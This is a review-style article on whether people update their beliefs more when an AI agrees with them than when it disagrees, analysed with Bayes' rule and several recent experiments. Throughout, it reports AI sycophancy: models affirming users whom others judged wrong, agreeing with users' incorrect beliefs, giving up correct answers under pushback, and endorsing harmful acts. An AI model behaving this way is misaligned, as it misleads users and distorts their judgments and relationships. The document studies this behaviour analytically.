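# Do people change their beliefs more when an AI agrees with them than when it disagrees?

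## What equal responses to agreement and disagreement would look like

People use AI assistants to look things up, and also to check views they already hold. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks whether films are getting longer, "or is it just me?" The assistant will probably say yes, and it will probably also say yes to a user who asks whether films are getting shorter.

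A user can become more confident in a belief when an AI agrees with it and less confident when the AI disagrees. Several experiments from 2025 and 2026 suggest that agreement raises people's confidence but disagreement hardly changes it. Judging this pattern requires a standard of comparison, because even someone who responds correctly to evidence will often change their confidence more in one direction than in the other.

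### Belief, confidence, attitude and choice

A study of the film question could measure the user's belief, confidence, attitude or choice. The belief is how likely the user thinks it is that films are getting longer, and belief updating is the change in that likelihood after they receive new information. Confidence is how sure they say they are of their answer. An attitude is an evaluation, such as thinking that studios should make shorter films, and it need not be true or false. A choice is what the user does, such as picking a 90-minute film over a three-hour one.

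When a person changes their answer, their stated confidence refers to the new answer, so it can rise even though their belief in the original claim has fallen. For example, a user who is 60% sure that films are getting longer might hear enough against it to drop to 33%. The user now answers that films are not getting longer, with 67% confidence. Their belief in the original claim has fallen by 27 points, while their stated confidence has risen by 7. Researchers also measure calibration, which is how closely stated confidence matches the share of answers that are correct. A well-calibrated person is right on 80% of the answers they give with 80% confidence.

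Measures of attitude can be similarly misleading. Many studies report attitude extremity, the distance of a person's stated attitude from the midpoint of the scale. If someone moves from 80 to 30 on a 100-point scale, their attitude has changed by 50 points, but their extremity has only fallen from 30 to 20.

A study's apparent result can depend on whether it measures people's choices or their confidence. In *What's the Difference?*, Röthlingshöfer, Löffler and colleagues (2026) asked 81 people to pick one of three diagnoses for a described patient, played them a recommendation presented as coming from an AI, and let them answer again. When the recommendation contradicted their diagnosis, participants changed it in 45.7% of trials, but their average confidence across all trials with a contradicting recommendation fell by only 0.09 points on a scale from 1 to 7. When the recommendation confirmed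 their diagnosis, their confidence rose by 0.96 points.

Counting only switched answers also misses people who move toward an AI's position without changing sides. In *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues, 2025), 304 participants rated factual claims and opinions on a slider from 0 to 100, before and after reading an AI response. They could not choose 50, so they had to take a side. The researchers recorded separately whether participants crossed the midpoint and how far they moved toward the AI's position. In 21.0% of all responses, participants switched to the side of an AI that had opposed them. In another 9.0%, they moved toward an opposing AI but stayed on their own side.

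### Bayes' rule and an even-handed user

The usual standard for belief updating is Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability that gives the correct belief after new evidence. Batista and Griffiths use it in its probability form: the new probability of a hypothesis is proportional to its old probability multiplied by the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true. Writing the same line for the opposite hypothesis and dividing one by the other removes the unknown constant and leaves a simpler rule:

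new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

Odds compare the chance that a claim is true with the chance that it is false, so a belief of 80% is odds of 4 to 1. The likelihood ratio measures the strength of a piece of evidence by dividing its probability if the claim is true by its probability if the claim is false. A ratio of 3 supports the claim, a ratio of 1/3 counts against it equally strongly, and a ratio of 1 does neither.

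Suppose that the film user, who is 80% sure, consults an adviser who is right 75% of the time on yes-or-no questions, whatever the user thinks. The adviser agrees with 75% of correct users and 25% of mistaken ones, so agreement has a likelihood ratio of 75/25, or 3. It raises the user's odds from 4:1 to 12:1, a belief of about 92%. The adviser disagrees with 25% of correct users and 75% of mistaken ones, so disagreement has a likelihood ratio of 1/3. It lowers the odds from 4:1 to about 1.33:1, a belief of about 57%.

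The user has treated the two replies alike, multiplying the odds by 3 in one case and dividing them by 3 in the other. Yet the user's confidence rises 12 percentage points after agreement and falls 23 after disagreement. The user should expect agreement 65% of the time and disagreement 35% of the time, so the average change is zero.

Röthlingshöfer and colleagues instead assume that a person who gave both kinds of reply equal weight would lose roughly as much confidence after disagreement as they would gain after agreement. In percentage points, that is true only for a person who starts at 50%. Someone who starts above 50% should lose more than they would gain, and someone who starts below 50% should lose less. The experiment does not show which case applies, because a participant's favourite among three diagnoses can have a probability below 50% and a rating of 4 out of 7 does not translate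 into a percentage. For participants who were more than 50% sure, though, the reported pattern is further from even-handed updating than the paper's comparison implies.

Asymmetric updating means responding more strongly to information that supports one's view than to equally strong information against it. Measuring changes in percentage points can hide this asymmetry. For example, a user might give agreement its full weight, tripling the odds they assign to their view, but give disagreement half its proper weight, multiplying those odds by the square root of 1/3 instead of by 1/3. Starting from 80%, this user would rise by about 12 points after agreement and fall by about 10 after disagreement, so a researcher comparing the two changes would see a nearly balanced response.

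The analysis so far treats the reply as a bare verdict, but a real assistant usually gives reasons. When it disagrees, it may reject or doubt the user's claim with little or no evidence (disagreement without reasons), or contest the claim with specific, relevant facts or arguments (disagreement with evidence). A table of average running times by decade has its own likelihood ratio, which may be far from 1 even if the adviser is mediocre. So people who ignore a bare "I doubt it" but respond to the table may be weighing both correctly.

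### What changes when the adviser is sycophantic

Sycophancy is an AI system's tendency to agree with, validate or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or good advice. Frequent agreement alone does not establish it, since users may often be right. Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* reports that chatbots asked for advice were 49% more likely than humans to affirm the user's existing view. Cases with an independent verdict are more telling. The radio station WUOT (2026) carried a report on researchers who gave AI models stories from an online forum where readers judge whether the writer behaved badly. When readers had found against the writer, as with one who left rubbish in a park that had no bins, the models sided with the writer about half the time.

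Factual questions allow a stricter test. Batista and Griffiths cite a 2025 study by Wang and colleagues in which models agreed with users' incorrect beliefs 63.7% of the time on average when users simply stated their opinion. The rate ranged from 46.6% to 95.1% across seven model families. The tendency also appeared in a test that UNESCO and University College London published in November 2026, which challenged 15 models on climate questions they had first answered correctly. Illingworth (2026) reports in *I Told ChatGPT I Was a Scientist* that all 15 gave up a significant share of their correct answers when the researchers objected.

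If the film user's adviser is sycophantic and agrees with 90% of correct users and 70% of incorrect ones, its agreement becomes weak evidence that the user is correct, with a likelihood ratio of 90/70, or about 1.29. The adviser disagrees with 10% of correct users and 30% of incorrect ones, so the likelihood ratio for disagreement is still 1/3.

| Adviser | Reply | Likelihood ratio | Belief, starting from 80% |
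|---|---|---|---|
| Right 75% of the time | Agrees | 3 | 92% |
| Right 75% of the time | Disagrees | 1/3 | 57% |
| Sycophantic | Agrees | 1.29 | 84% |
| Sycophantic | Disagrees | 1/3 | 57% |

A user who knows that an assistant is sycophantic should therefore give its disagreement more weight than its agreement, the reverse of the reported pattern. The same conclusion holds for any adviser that agrees with correct users more often than with incorrect ones, provided the two rates of agreement add up to more than 100%. If the adviser agrees equally often with both groups, neither reply is evidence of whether the user is correct.

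Few users know these rates. A user who mistakes the sycophantic adviser for the ordinary one will move to 92% after hearing agreement, when only 84% is warranted. This user is overconfident but hasn't reasoned badly. Batista and Griffiths analyse such a user, who applies Bayes' rule correctly but doesn't realise that the chatbot is selecting what to show them. That mistake can explain too large a response to agreement but not a missing response to disagreement, because a user who makes it should still fall to 57% when the adviser disagrees.

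### Three claims about disagreement

The claims that disagreement has no effect, that it has a smaller effect than agreement, and that it strengthens the disputed belief each need their own evidence, and evidence for one can count against another. People who worry about how users respond to correction often confuse these claims. Full Fact's *Does the “backfire effect” exist—and does it matter for factcheckers?* describes, for example, fact-checkers who have heard that corrections make some people believe a false claim more strongly and conclude that fact-checking is "ineffective, or even counterproductive".

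To show that disagreement has no effect, a study has to measure more than one outcome and estimate the effect on each precisely enough to rule out a change that would matter. A small average change is weak support, since it can combine people who became less sure of their answer with people who switched answers and felt sure of the new one. Salvador (2026) reports direct evidence of an effect in *Study links conflicting AI advice to lower confidence in decisions*. In a 440-person experiment, conflicting advice presented as coming from an AI was associated with lower confidence. The decline was larger among participants who rejected the advice, so people can keep their answer and still become less sure of it.

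Asymmetric updating means that disagreement has a smaller effect on beliefs than agreement does, though disagreement can still have a considerable effect. Testing for it requires some idea of how strong the two replies were as evidence, which most experiments do not measure. A common explanation for this pattern is motivated reasoning, in which the conclusion people want to reach affects how they process information. For instance, they may look for flaws only in the arguments they dislike. Motivated reasoning is only one possible cause of asymmetric updating, and researchers use formal models of biased updating to investigate which causes could produce it.

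A correction backfires when it leaves people believing the corrected claim more strongly than if they had not seen it. In *Searching for the Backfire Effect*, Swire-Thompson, DeGutis and Lazer (2020) distinguish this from weaker failures. People may accept a correction but keep using the false claim in their reasoning, or drift back toward believing it over the following weeks. In both cases the correction moved them in the right direction, even if too little or too briefly. In the film example, a fall from 80% to 75% would be an under-reaction to the adviser's objection, and only a rise above 80% would suggest backfire.

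Researchers can also test for asymmetry by showing the same evidence to people who start on opposite sides. Parallel updating occurs when these people move in the same direction by similar amounts. For example, if one person is 80% sure that films are getting longer and another is 20% sure, a fact with a likelihood ratio of 1/3 should move them to about 57% and 8%. Both people's odds fall by the same factor, and they still disagree. The fact contradicts the first person's view and supports the second's, so if groups like these update in parallel, they are giving disagreement about as much weight as agreement.

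### Ceilings and control groups

Someone who is 80% sure of a belief can become at most 20 points more sure but up to 80 points less sure. This ceiling can make agreement look weak however strongly people respond to it. In the study by Wu and colleagues, participants moved about 25 points further toward the AI when they thought it disagreed with them than when they thought it agreed, the opposite of the reported asymmetry. Some of that gap must come from the slider, since a person already on the AI's side can move at most 50 points toward it, while a person on the other side can move more than 50. In the diagnosis experiment, average confidence began near 4.4 out of 7, which left slightly more room to fall than to rise, so lack of room cannot explain why confidence rose after agreement and barely fell after contradiction.

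Converting answers into odds removes part of the problem, but an answer of 100% has no finite odds, and rounding makes the odds unreliable for answers close to 100%. Comparing people who gave the same initial answer is often more practical.

If users of an agreeing chatbot end up surer than users of a disagreeing one, the agreement may have raised confidence, the disagreement may have lowered it, or both. Telling these apart requires a control group that had no such conversation. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) raise this problem with earlier work on sycophancy in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*. Their experiment compared an ordinary chatbot, a version prompted to be more sycophantic, and no chat. The ordinary chatbot drew people with opposite initial leanings closer together, and the more sycophantic version did so less. If they had compared only the two chatbots, they could have concluded that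 sycophancy drives people apart, but even the more sycophantic version did not do that compared with no chat.

A study that measures the same people before and after a conversation still needs a control group. Ratings contain random error, so people who give an extreme answer the first time tend to give a milder one the second time, whatever happens in between. Swire-Thompson and colleagues point out that this effect, called regression to the mean, can look like a correction backfiring. People who began with very low belief in a false claim report somewhat more belief after the correction, but would have done so without it. Similarly, people who began very sure of a claim can report less belief the second time, which can look like a response to disagreement. *Correcting vaccine misinformation* guarded against this by questioning participants before a correction, immediately afterwards and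 a week later, and by asking the same questions of a group that received no correction.

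## Advice on personal dilemmas and conflicts

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (2026), Cheng, Lee and colleagues cite a survey in which nearly half of American adults under 30 had sought relationship advice from an AI. People who ask for such advice have often already made up their minds, so the AI can agree or disagree with them. Many of these problems have no answer to look up, unlike factual questions such as whether films are getting longer.

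### Hypothetical dilemmas with no right answer

Researchers can test the effect of AI advice on personal dilemmas by giving people hypothetical ones, asking them to choose what to do and rate their confidence, and then showing them an AI reply that either agrees with their reasoning or challenges it. Agreement might make participants more confident, while a challenge might produce no statistically significant fall in confidence.

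A change that is not statistically significant may still be real, because data that are compatible with no change may be just as compatible with a sizeable one. Such a result therefore doesn't show that people listen to an AI only when it agrees with them.

This could happen, to use invented numbers, if 240 participants received each reply and individual changes in confidence had a standard deviation of one point on the rating scale. Each group's average change would have a margin of error of about 0.13 points. If confidence rose by 0.20 points after agreement and fell by 0.10 after a challenge, the rise would be statistically significant and the fall would not. Yet the true rise could be as small as 0.07 points and the true fall as large as 0.23.

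Researchers have to compare the sizes of the two changes directly to find out whether agreement had the larger effect. In this example, the sizes differ by 0.10 points, with a margin of error of about 0.18, so the experiment would not have shown that either effect was larger.

A direct comparison can also mislead if confidence drifts for reasons unrelated to the AI. People who rate the same choice twice may be more confident the second time because they have thought about it longer. Suppose this adds 0.05 points to everyone's rating, agreement adds a further 0.15, and a challenge subtracts 0.15. The researchers would see a rise of 0.20 and a fall of 0.10, although the two replies had equally large effects. To measure this drift, researchers need a group that rates its confidence twice without reading a reply.

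Even a true difference between the two changes would not show that participants reasoned badly, because an experiment of this kind cannot measure how far they should have moved. Bayes' rule applies to claims that can be true or false, and "I should tell my friend that her husband is cheating" may not be one. A participant could treat the AI's reply as evidence about a related claim, such as whether most people would do the same or whether the plan has a consequence they overlooked, but each of those claims has its own likelihood ratio. Someone who thinks the choice depends on their own values could reasonably ignore both replies. Someone could also accept a challenge to their reasoning and keep their choice because they had other reasons for it.

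Researchers can also ask participants how human the AI seemed and how well it understood emotion. These ratings could help explain any difference between how people respond to agreement and disagreement. A participant who thinks the AI missed the emotional point of a dilemma has a reason to discount its objection, so it would be sensible for them to change their belief only a little in response.

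### How often models side with people whom others judge to be wrong

Cheng and colleagues (*Science*, March 2026) used other people's judgment as a substitute for a right answer. The section on sycophancy already discussed two results from this paper, the finding that chatbots affirm users 49% more often than humans do and the test on forum posts, so they do not count as separate evidence.

The researchers first tested 11 language models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o, versions of Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini, and seven models with downloadable weights. They gave the models 3,027 requests for advice, 2,000 posts from the forum r/AmITheAsshole in which readers had ruled against the writer, and 6,560 statements about potentially harmful acts, such as a plan to paste a former supervisor's signature onto a document. Another language model classified the replies, and the researchers calculated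 the share of explicit verdicts that affirmed the user's action.

On the requests for advice, humans affirmed the user's action 39% of the time, and the models' rate was 48% higher on average. This increase appears to be in percentage points, since the paper's chart labels each model with its difference from the human rate. That would put the models' rate at about 87%. If it is a relative increase, their rate was about 58%. On the forum posts, the models sided with the writer 51% of the time.

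On average, models endorsed the harmful act in 47% of the replies that either affirmed or rejected it. The median model gave an explicit verdict on only 1,432 of the 6,560 statements. A model with that many verdicts and a 47% endorsement rate would have endorsed about a tenth of all the harmful acts it read about.

The comparison with humans also depends on which humans serve as the baseline. Simanaitis (2026), in *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy*, quotes a letter to *Science* from Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University, who objected that highly rated online comments may not reflect real-life conversation, where people also flatter each other. In their reply, *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, Cheng and colleagues agreed that no single human baseline is perfect. They had chosen people with no stake in the conflict because many users regard an AI as a neutral outsider, and they found the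 same pattern with paid online workers as the baseline. They left open whether a user's friends would be more or less flattering than strangers.

Meng's objection matters less for a user who wants to know how much evidence an AI's approval provides. If the forum's verdicts are correct, the models approved of 51% of the people who were in the wrong. Even if a model approved of everyone who was in the right, its approval would be only about twice as likely for them as for people in the wrong. A user who was 50% sure of being in the right should therefore become at most 66% sure after getting approval. Disapproval can be much more informative. If a model approved of 90% of the people who were in the right, it would disapprove of 10% of them and 49% of the people in the wrong. After disapproval, the same user's confidence should fall from 50% to 17%.

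### Three experiments on being in the right

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 US participants in total, registering their plans before collecting the data. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in one of four dilemmas adapted from forum posts. Forum readers had judged the writer of each post to be in the wrong, but GPT-4o's reply had supported the writer. Participants did not know the readers' judgment. They read an AI-generated reply that affirmed or disapproved of what they had supposedly done, then wrote a message to the other person in the dilemma. They also rated how far they were in the right and how willing they were to repair the relationship.

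The third experiment was closer to ordinary use. Participants recalled a conflict from their own lives and discussed it with an AI in an eight-round live chat. One version of the AI affirmed their behaviour about as often as leading commercial systems do, and the other was not sycophantic.

In all three experiments, participants who received affirmation felt more in the right and were less willing to apologise, try to improve the situation or change their own behaviour. The table gives the estimated differences between the two groups on scales from 1 to 7, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

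| Experiment | Participants | Being in the right, affirmed minus not affirmed | Willingness to repair, affirmed minus not affirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dilemma, varying the AI's tone | 804 | +2.07 (1.75 to 2.39) | −1.34 (−1.65 to −1.03) |
| Imagined dilemma, varying the stated source | 801 | +1.55 (1.21 to 1.88) | −1.04 (−1.36 to −0.71) |
| Live chat about a real conflict | 800 | +1.03 (0.81 to 1.26) | −0.49 (−0.75 to −0.22) |

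The letters that participants wrote to the other person also differed. In an exploratory analysis, 75% of participants who had not received affirmation apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had.

The differences were smallest in the live chat, even though it was the longest exchange. A plausible reason is that people know far more about their own conflicts than about a dilemma they have just read, so the AI's opinion adds less. But the live chat also differed from the prepared replies in content and format, and the experiments cannot separate these explanations.

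The researchers tested whether a warm, human-like tone explained the effect, but tone made no significant difference to how right participants felt or how willing they were to repair the relationship. Whether participants thought the reply came from a person or an AI made no significant difference either. In the experiment that varied the stated source, affirmation had a larger effect on participants who saw the adviser as more objective. It is reasonable to give more weight to an objective adviser's opinion, so their mistake may have been in thinking the adviser was objective. However, participants rated the adviser after reading its reply, and some may have judged it more objective because it had persuaded them.

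### Which reply moved people

These experiments show that affirming replies and their opposite have different effects, but not which of the two changed people's minds. Participants reported their judgments after the reply or conversation, and the researchers had no control group that received neither kind of reply.

The group averages show how large this uncertainty is. Cheng and colleagues give each difference in points and as a percentage of the average in the group without affirmation, so the averages can be estimated. In the live chat, participants who talked to the non-sycophantic AI rated themselves at about 4.2 out of 7 for being in the right, and those who talked to the affirming AI at about 5.2. If participants would have said 4.2 without any chat, affirmation accounts for the whole gap. If they would have said 5.2, affirmation had no effect and the other AI lowered their rating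 by a full point. If they would have said 4.7, the two AIs had equal and opposite effects.

The same calculation for the imagined dilemmas gives averages of about 5.3 and 5.1 after affirmation, close to the figure for the live chat. After disapproval they were about 3.3 and 3.6, well below it. So the gap varied across the three experiments mainly because the groups without affirmation differed. This would make sense if disapproval caused much of the gap and had less effect on people defending their own conduct. But the evidence for this is weak, because people may have started with different opinions about the imagined dilemmas than about their own conflicts.

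The paper's title says that sycophantic AI "decreases prosocial intentions", which would explain the effect on willingness to repair. But the data fit equally well with the disapproving AI having increased those intentions. If it persuaded people to apologise when they would otherwise have stood firm, that would be evidence that disagreement can persuade people, at least in this setting.

The disapproving replies may also have given people more to think about. The researchers found that sycophantic replies were significantly less likely to mention or consider the other person's point of view. A reply that explains how a neighbour or sister probably experienced the quarrel is more like disagreement with evidence than disagreement alone, and participants may have been responding to the new information. To isolate the effect of agreement, an experiment would have to give both groups the same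 facts about the other person and change only the conclusion.

Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral condition. They report that participants often took supposedly neutral replies as implicit approval, which makes a neutral chatbot an unreliable baseline. An unmodified commercial chatbot may also be unreliable as a baseline, because it may itself be sycophantic. Lee (2026) describes an experiment with this limitation in *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다*. In it, Hall and Hart had 438 people discuss a relationship problem with a validating, challenging or default chatbot. A group that recalled and rated a conflict without talking to any AI would provide a baseline unaffected by chatbot replies. Asking all participants for a rating before the chat as well would show how much each person's view changed.

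The missing group matters less to a company deciding how its assistant should respond. The affirming AI in the live chat endorsed users' actions about as often as existing products do, so the comparison estimates the effect of replacing those products with a less agreeable assistant. On average, users would feel about one point less in the right on the seven-point scale and be about half a point more willing to repair the relationship. Whether that is an improvement depends on the conflict. In the imagined dilemmas, a crowd had at least judged that the writer behaved badly, but in the live chat nobody had heard the other side, and some participants may have been in the right.

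### Trust and the wish to return

Across Cheng and colleagues' experiments, participants preferred the AI that affirmed them and rated its replies about 9 to 15% higher in quality. Affirmation also raised trust in the AI's competence by 6 to 8% and in its integrity by 6 to 9%. Participants were about 13% more likely to say that they would return to it with similar questions. In the live chat, this difference was 0.61 points out of 7, with a confidence interval from 0.33 to 0.88.

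How much participants said they trusted a reply's author was a poor guide to how much the reply influenced them, so a disapproving AI may still change people's minds even if they trust it less. Participants who were told that a reply came from an AI instead of a person trusted its author less, rated the reply lower in quality and were less inclined to return. But their judgments of the conflict shifted by about as much as those of participants who believed that a person had written it.

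People's preference for assistants that affirm them could matter more for what they hear next. If they return to those assistants and abandon the ones that object, they will meet less disagreement over time, even if they respond to each objection as strongly as they should. Cheng and colleagues warn that developers therefore have little commercial reason to reduce sycophancy. In the letter that Simanaitis quotes, Meng adds that reducing it could put some people off by making assistants seem less empathetic and less usable. However, the experiments measured only whether people intended to return after one exchange, and users may later think differently about an assistant if following its flattering advice makes a quarrel worse.

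## Self-diagnosis with an AI symptom checker

Röthlingshöfer and colleagues studied a simulated symptom checker, a program that suggests which illness might explain a set of symptoms. Unlike Cheng and colleagues, they recorded each person's choice and confidence both before and after each piece of advice, and the AI sometimes agreed and sometimes disagreed with every participant.

The 81 participants each read short descriptions of eight patients, making 648 trials in all. The AI's spoken recommendation confirmed the participant's diagnosis for four patients and named a different one for the other four. In both cases, the AI spent two or three sentences connecting the recommended diagnosis to the symptoms, for instance by pointing out that the symptoms began right after a large meal. Participants may have learned more from this brief explanation when the AI contradicted them, since people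 who have just picked a diagnosis have probably already noticed the symptoms that fit it.

| | AI confirmed the diagnosis | AI contradicted the diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Trials | 324 | 324 |
| Participant changed diagnosis | 1.2% | 45.7% |
| Average confidence before, out of 7 | 4.46 | 4.42 |
| Average confidence after, out of 7 | 5.42 | 4.34 |
| Average time to final decision | 2.7 seconds | 6.0 seconds |

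After the AI contradicted them, 79% of participants changed at least one diagnosis, so the changes did not come from just a few easily led people. Participants heard half the recommendations in an expressive, human-like voice and half in a flat, machine-like one. They rated the expressive voice as warmer and more trustworthy, but which voice they heard made no measurable difference to their choices or confidence.

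### Why average confidence barely fell

On 176 of the 324 contradicted trials, participants kept their diagnosis and their confidence fell by an average of 0.36 points. On the other 148, they switched, and their confidence in the new diagnosis was on average 0.24 points higher than their confidence in the old one had been. Together these give the small average fall:

(176 × −0.36 + 148 × 0.24) ÷ 324 ≈ −0.09

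The rise of 0.24 compares ratings of two different diagnoses, so it can hide a loss of belief in the original one.

Pescetelli and Yeung (2020) dealt with this problem in *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation* by counting confidence as negative after a change of mind. Their participants judged which of two boxes contained more dots. Someone who went from a confidence of 4 in the left box to 3 in the right box was counted as losing 7 points.

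Applying this rule to the symptom checker reverses the apparent asymmetry. If the participants who switched began at the average confidence of 4.42, they ended at −4.66, a loss of about 9 points. The average loss across all contradicted trials would then be about 4.3 points, more than four times the gain after confirmation. This estimate is crude because the rule suits a choice between two answers better than one among three, and leaves much more room for losses than for gains. But it shows how strongly the result depends on how researchers score a switch.

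The scoring problem doesn't affect participants who kept their diagnosis, because both of their ratings refer to the same answer. Ratings still changed more after confirmation than after contradiction. They fell by 0.36 points among participants who kept their diagnosis after the AI contradicted it, and rose by 0.96 points among participants whose diagnosis it confirmed, almost none of whom switched.

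The paper's own comparison of the two changes does not test this asymmetry, because it measures only the gap between them. The estimated gap is 1.08 points on the trials where participants kept their diagnosis, but a gain of 0.54 points after confirmation and an equal loss after contradiction would produce the same gap. The average of the two changes is better evidence, because it would be zero if they were equal and opposite. In the model for all trials, the estimated average is +0.31 (95% confidence interval 0.21 to 0.42).

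Part of this surplus could come from rating the same case twice. The study can't rule this out, because every participant received a recommendation between the two ratings. If rating the case again added 0.3 points by itself, confirmation would have added about 0.66 points. Contradiction would have subtracted about the same amount for people who kept their diagnosis, so the asymmetry among them would disappear.

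### Confirmation bias or deference to the AI

Röthlingshöfer and colleagues attribute the pattern to confirmation bias, the tendency to give more weight to information that fits what one already believes. They argue that automation bias, which is relying too heavily on an automated system, cannot explain the confidence ratings, because someone who deferred to the AI should update by similar amounts whether it agreed or disagreed. Automation bias could also explain the changes in diagnosis, since participants often changed their diagnosis after the AI contradicted it and almost never after the AI confirmed it.

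This argument leaves out cases with three possible answers. Suppose a user gives their own diagnosis a 50% chance and each of the other two 25%, and thinks the AI is right 60% of the time and otherwise equally likely to name either wrong diagnosis. The AI will then confirm the user's diagnosis 60% of the time if it is right and 20% of the time if it is wrong, so confirmation has a likelihood ratio of 3.

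Contradiction is weaker evidence than confirmation, so an even-handed user should respond less strongly to it. If the user is right, the AI will name a particular rival diagnosis 20% of the time. If the user is wrong, it will name that rival 60% of the time when the rival is correct and 20% when the third diagnosis is correct, an average of 40%. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1/2, not 1/3.

The table compares this trusting user with a sceptical one who thinks the AI is right only 43% of the time, slightly better than a random guess. Both apply Bayes' rule correctly.

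| User | Confidence before | After confirmation | After contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusting | 50% | 75% | Switches, 50% sure of the new diagnosis and 33% of the old |
| Sceptical | 50% | 60% | Keeps the old diagnosis, 44% sure |

In a group with equal numbers of trusting users and sceptics, average confidence would rise by 17.5 points after confirmation and fall by only about 3 after contradiction, with half the users switching. Excluding those who switched would leave only sceptics, whose confidence would fall by about 6 points. That is still only about a third of the average gain after confirmation, but the gain includes the trusting users, who respond most strongly to the AI.

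These invented numbers resemble the experiment's results closely enough to show that the results can be explained without confirmation bias. Participants may still have had that bias, because a rating out of 7 does not measure how likely someone thought each diagnosis was. If participants had divided 100% among the three diagnoses before and after the advice, the researchers could have directly measured how much their belief in the original answer fell.

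People kept their own answer on more than half of the trials where the AI contradicted it, which rules out an extreme form of deference in which people always adopt the AI's answer.

Röthlingshöfer and colleagues also point out that participants decided faster when the AI confirmed their diagnosis, but this would happen even without bias. Participants only had to repeat their choice when the AI agreed, but they had two diagnoses to compare when it disagreed. If they had dismissed the contradictions without considering them, they should have decided quickly in those cases too.

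The experiment cannot show whether participants relied on the AI too much or too little, because it had no correct answers. The researchers, who are not medical professionals, wrote the cases from an artificially generated dataset of diseases and symptoms, and no clinician validated them. The AI's advice was a fixed script, so participants could not ask it to defend its diagnosis. Participants also judged a stranger's symptoms. If the symptoms were their own, they might be more reluctant to give up a diagnosis they hoped for, or might trust what they felt over generic advice.

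The study used a convenience sample. Sixteen people took part at a live event for a slice of pizza, and the others came from the researchers' extended personal networks. About 85% of participants were under 35. The researchers did not preregister the study.

### Wagers after another person's judgment

An older experiment on advice from people avoids several of these problems. In *Confirmation bias in the utilization of others' opinion strength* (Kappes, Harvey and colleagues, 2020), participants judged whether a house was on the market for more or less than a stated price and wagered up to 60 cents on their answer. They later saw what they believed was a partner's answer and wager, though an algorithm had generated both. They could then change their wager but not their answer, so switching answers could not hide a loss of confidence in the original one.

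The 31 participants included in the analysis raised their wagers by an average of 7.94 cents when the partner agreed and lowered them by 3.57 cents when the partner disagreed. When they saw no opinion from the partner, their wagers changed by only 0.09 cents, so a second chance to wager does not explain the difference. A lack of room on the scale does not explain it either, because Kappes and colleagues chose the range so that the average first wager, about 32 cents, would have similar room to rise or fall.

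When a question has only two possible answers, agreement and disagreement from an equally accurate partner are equally strong evidence. A participant who thinks that they and their partner are each right 60% of the time should become 69% sure after agreement and 50% sure after disagreement. At 50%, they have no financial reason to wager more than the minimum. Cutting the wager by less than 4 cents therefore looks like an under-reaction, although wagers also depend on how much people like risk.

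Participants' final wagers were also larger when an agreeing partner had wagered more, but the size of a disagreeing partner's wager made no significant difference. Participants remembered the partner's wager equally well in both cases, so they had apparently noticed the disagreeing partner's wager but not used it. *Side- and similarity-biases during confidence conformity* reports a similar imbalance in a memory experiment, where people gained more confidence after meeting someone who agreed with them than they lost after meeting someone who disagreed.

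The wager experiment is stronger evidence of asymmetric updating than the symptom-checker experiment, but it may be less relevant to AI assistants. Kappes and colleagues didn't let people change their answers, because earlier research had found more confirmation bias when people were committed to a choice. They also cite a study in which people could reverse their judgments, were paid for accuracy and showed no confirmation bias. People who consult a symptom checker can change their minds, and in the symptom-checker experiment they often did.

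### When people are already sure

People sometimes show the bias even when they are free to change their answer. Rollwage, Loosen and colleagues (2020), in *Confidence drives a neural confirmation bias*, showed people a cloud of moving dots, asked whether it was moving left or right, and then showed them a second cloud before they gave a final answer. The second cloud always moved in the same direction as the first, so it confirmed correct first answers and contradicted mistaken ones.

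The researchers ran three small experiments, with 28, 23 and 25 participants. In the first, they increased the number of dots moving in each direction, which made people slightly more confident but no more accurate. Participants whose confidence rose most also became less likely to change their minds.

Confident people can have a good reason to change their minds less often, because they may have seen stronger evidence the first time. Rollwage and colleagues separated this effect from bias with a model in which people accumulate evidence until they reach a decision. A confident person can reasonably start the second round closer to choosing their first answer again, but should still take in new evidence at the same rate whichever answer it supports. In the second experiment, confident participants did start closer, but they also accumulated evidence faster when it confirmed their first answer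 and more slowly when it contradicted it. Brain recordings in the third experiment showed the same bias, with the response to contrary evidence largely disappearing after confident decisions.

If AI advice works the same way, some very confident users of the symptom checker may have hardly responded to contradiction, and the average result would not show it. Röthlingshöfer and colleagues have published the data from each trial, so other researchers can check whether people who were more confident at first responded less to contradiction.

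### Experts whose mistakes an AI repeats

Agreement does the most harm when the user and the AI are both wrong. Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues (2024) studied this problem, known as false confirmation, in *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right*. The participants were 28 pathology staff, most with more than 15 years of experience. They estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an estimate from a real AI model. Emely Rosbach also co-wrote the symptom-checker paper, so the two research groups overlap.

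The researchers looked at cases in which a participant's first and final estimates were both wrong by more than five percentage points. When the AI's estimate was within 15 points of the participant's first one, it had a weight of 0.60 in the final estimate. When it was further away, its weight was 0.43. Participants also reported more confidence when the AI's estimate was close to their first one, averaging 3.87 out of 5 compared with 3.24.

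These differences are weak evidence of confirmation bias. Based on the standard errors, the difference in weights, 0.17, has a margin of error of about 0.35, so the true difference could be zero. Rosbach and colleagues also selected the two sets of cases differently. They required the AI and the participant to err in the same direction when their estimates were close, but not when they were far apart. The difference in confidence might come from the images, since a difficult image could make an expert unsure and also push the two estimates apart.

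Time pressure seemed to weaken the bias, though the researchers had expected the opposite. A ten-second countdown made participants rely more on the AI. Across all the images, they moved 55% of the way from their first estimate to the AI's, compared with about 49% when they had no time limit.

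## Political conversations with agreeing and disagreeing chatbots

Political attitudes, such as support for gun control, have no correct answer, unlike estimates of how many cells in an image are cancerous. Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025) studied how chatbots affect these attitudes in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, which reports three experiments with 3,285 people. Unlike Cheng and colleagues, they included a control group that talked to a chatbot about an unrelated topic, so their design can show whether agreement or disagreement changed people's minds. They released the study as a preprint in September 2025, and *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (November 2026) still cites that first version.

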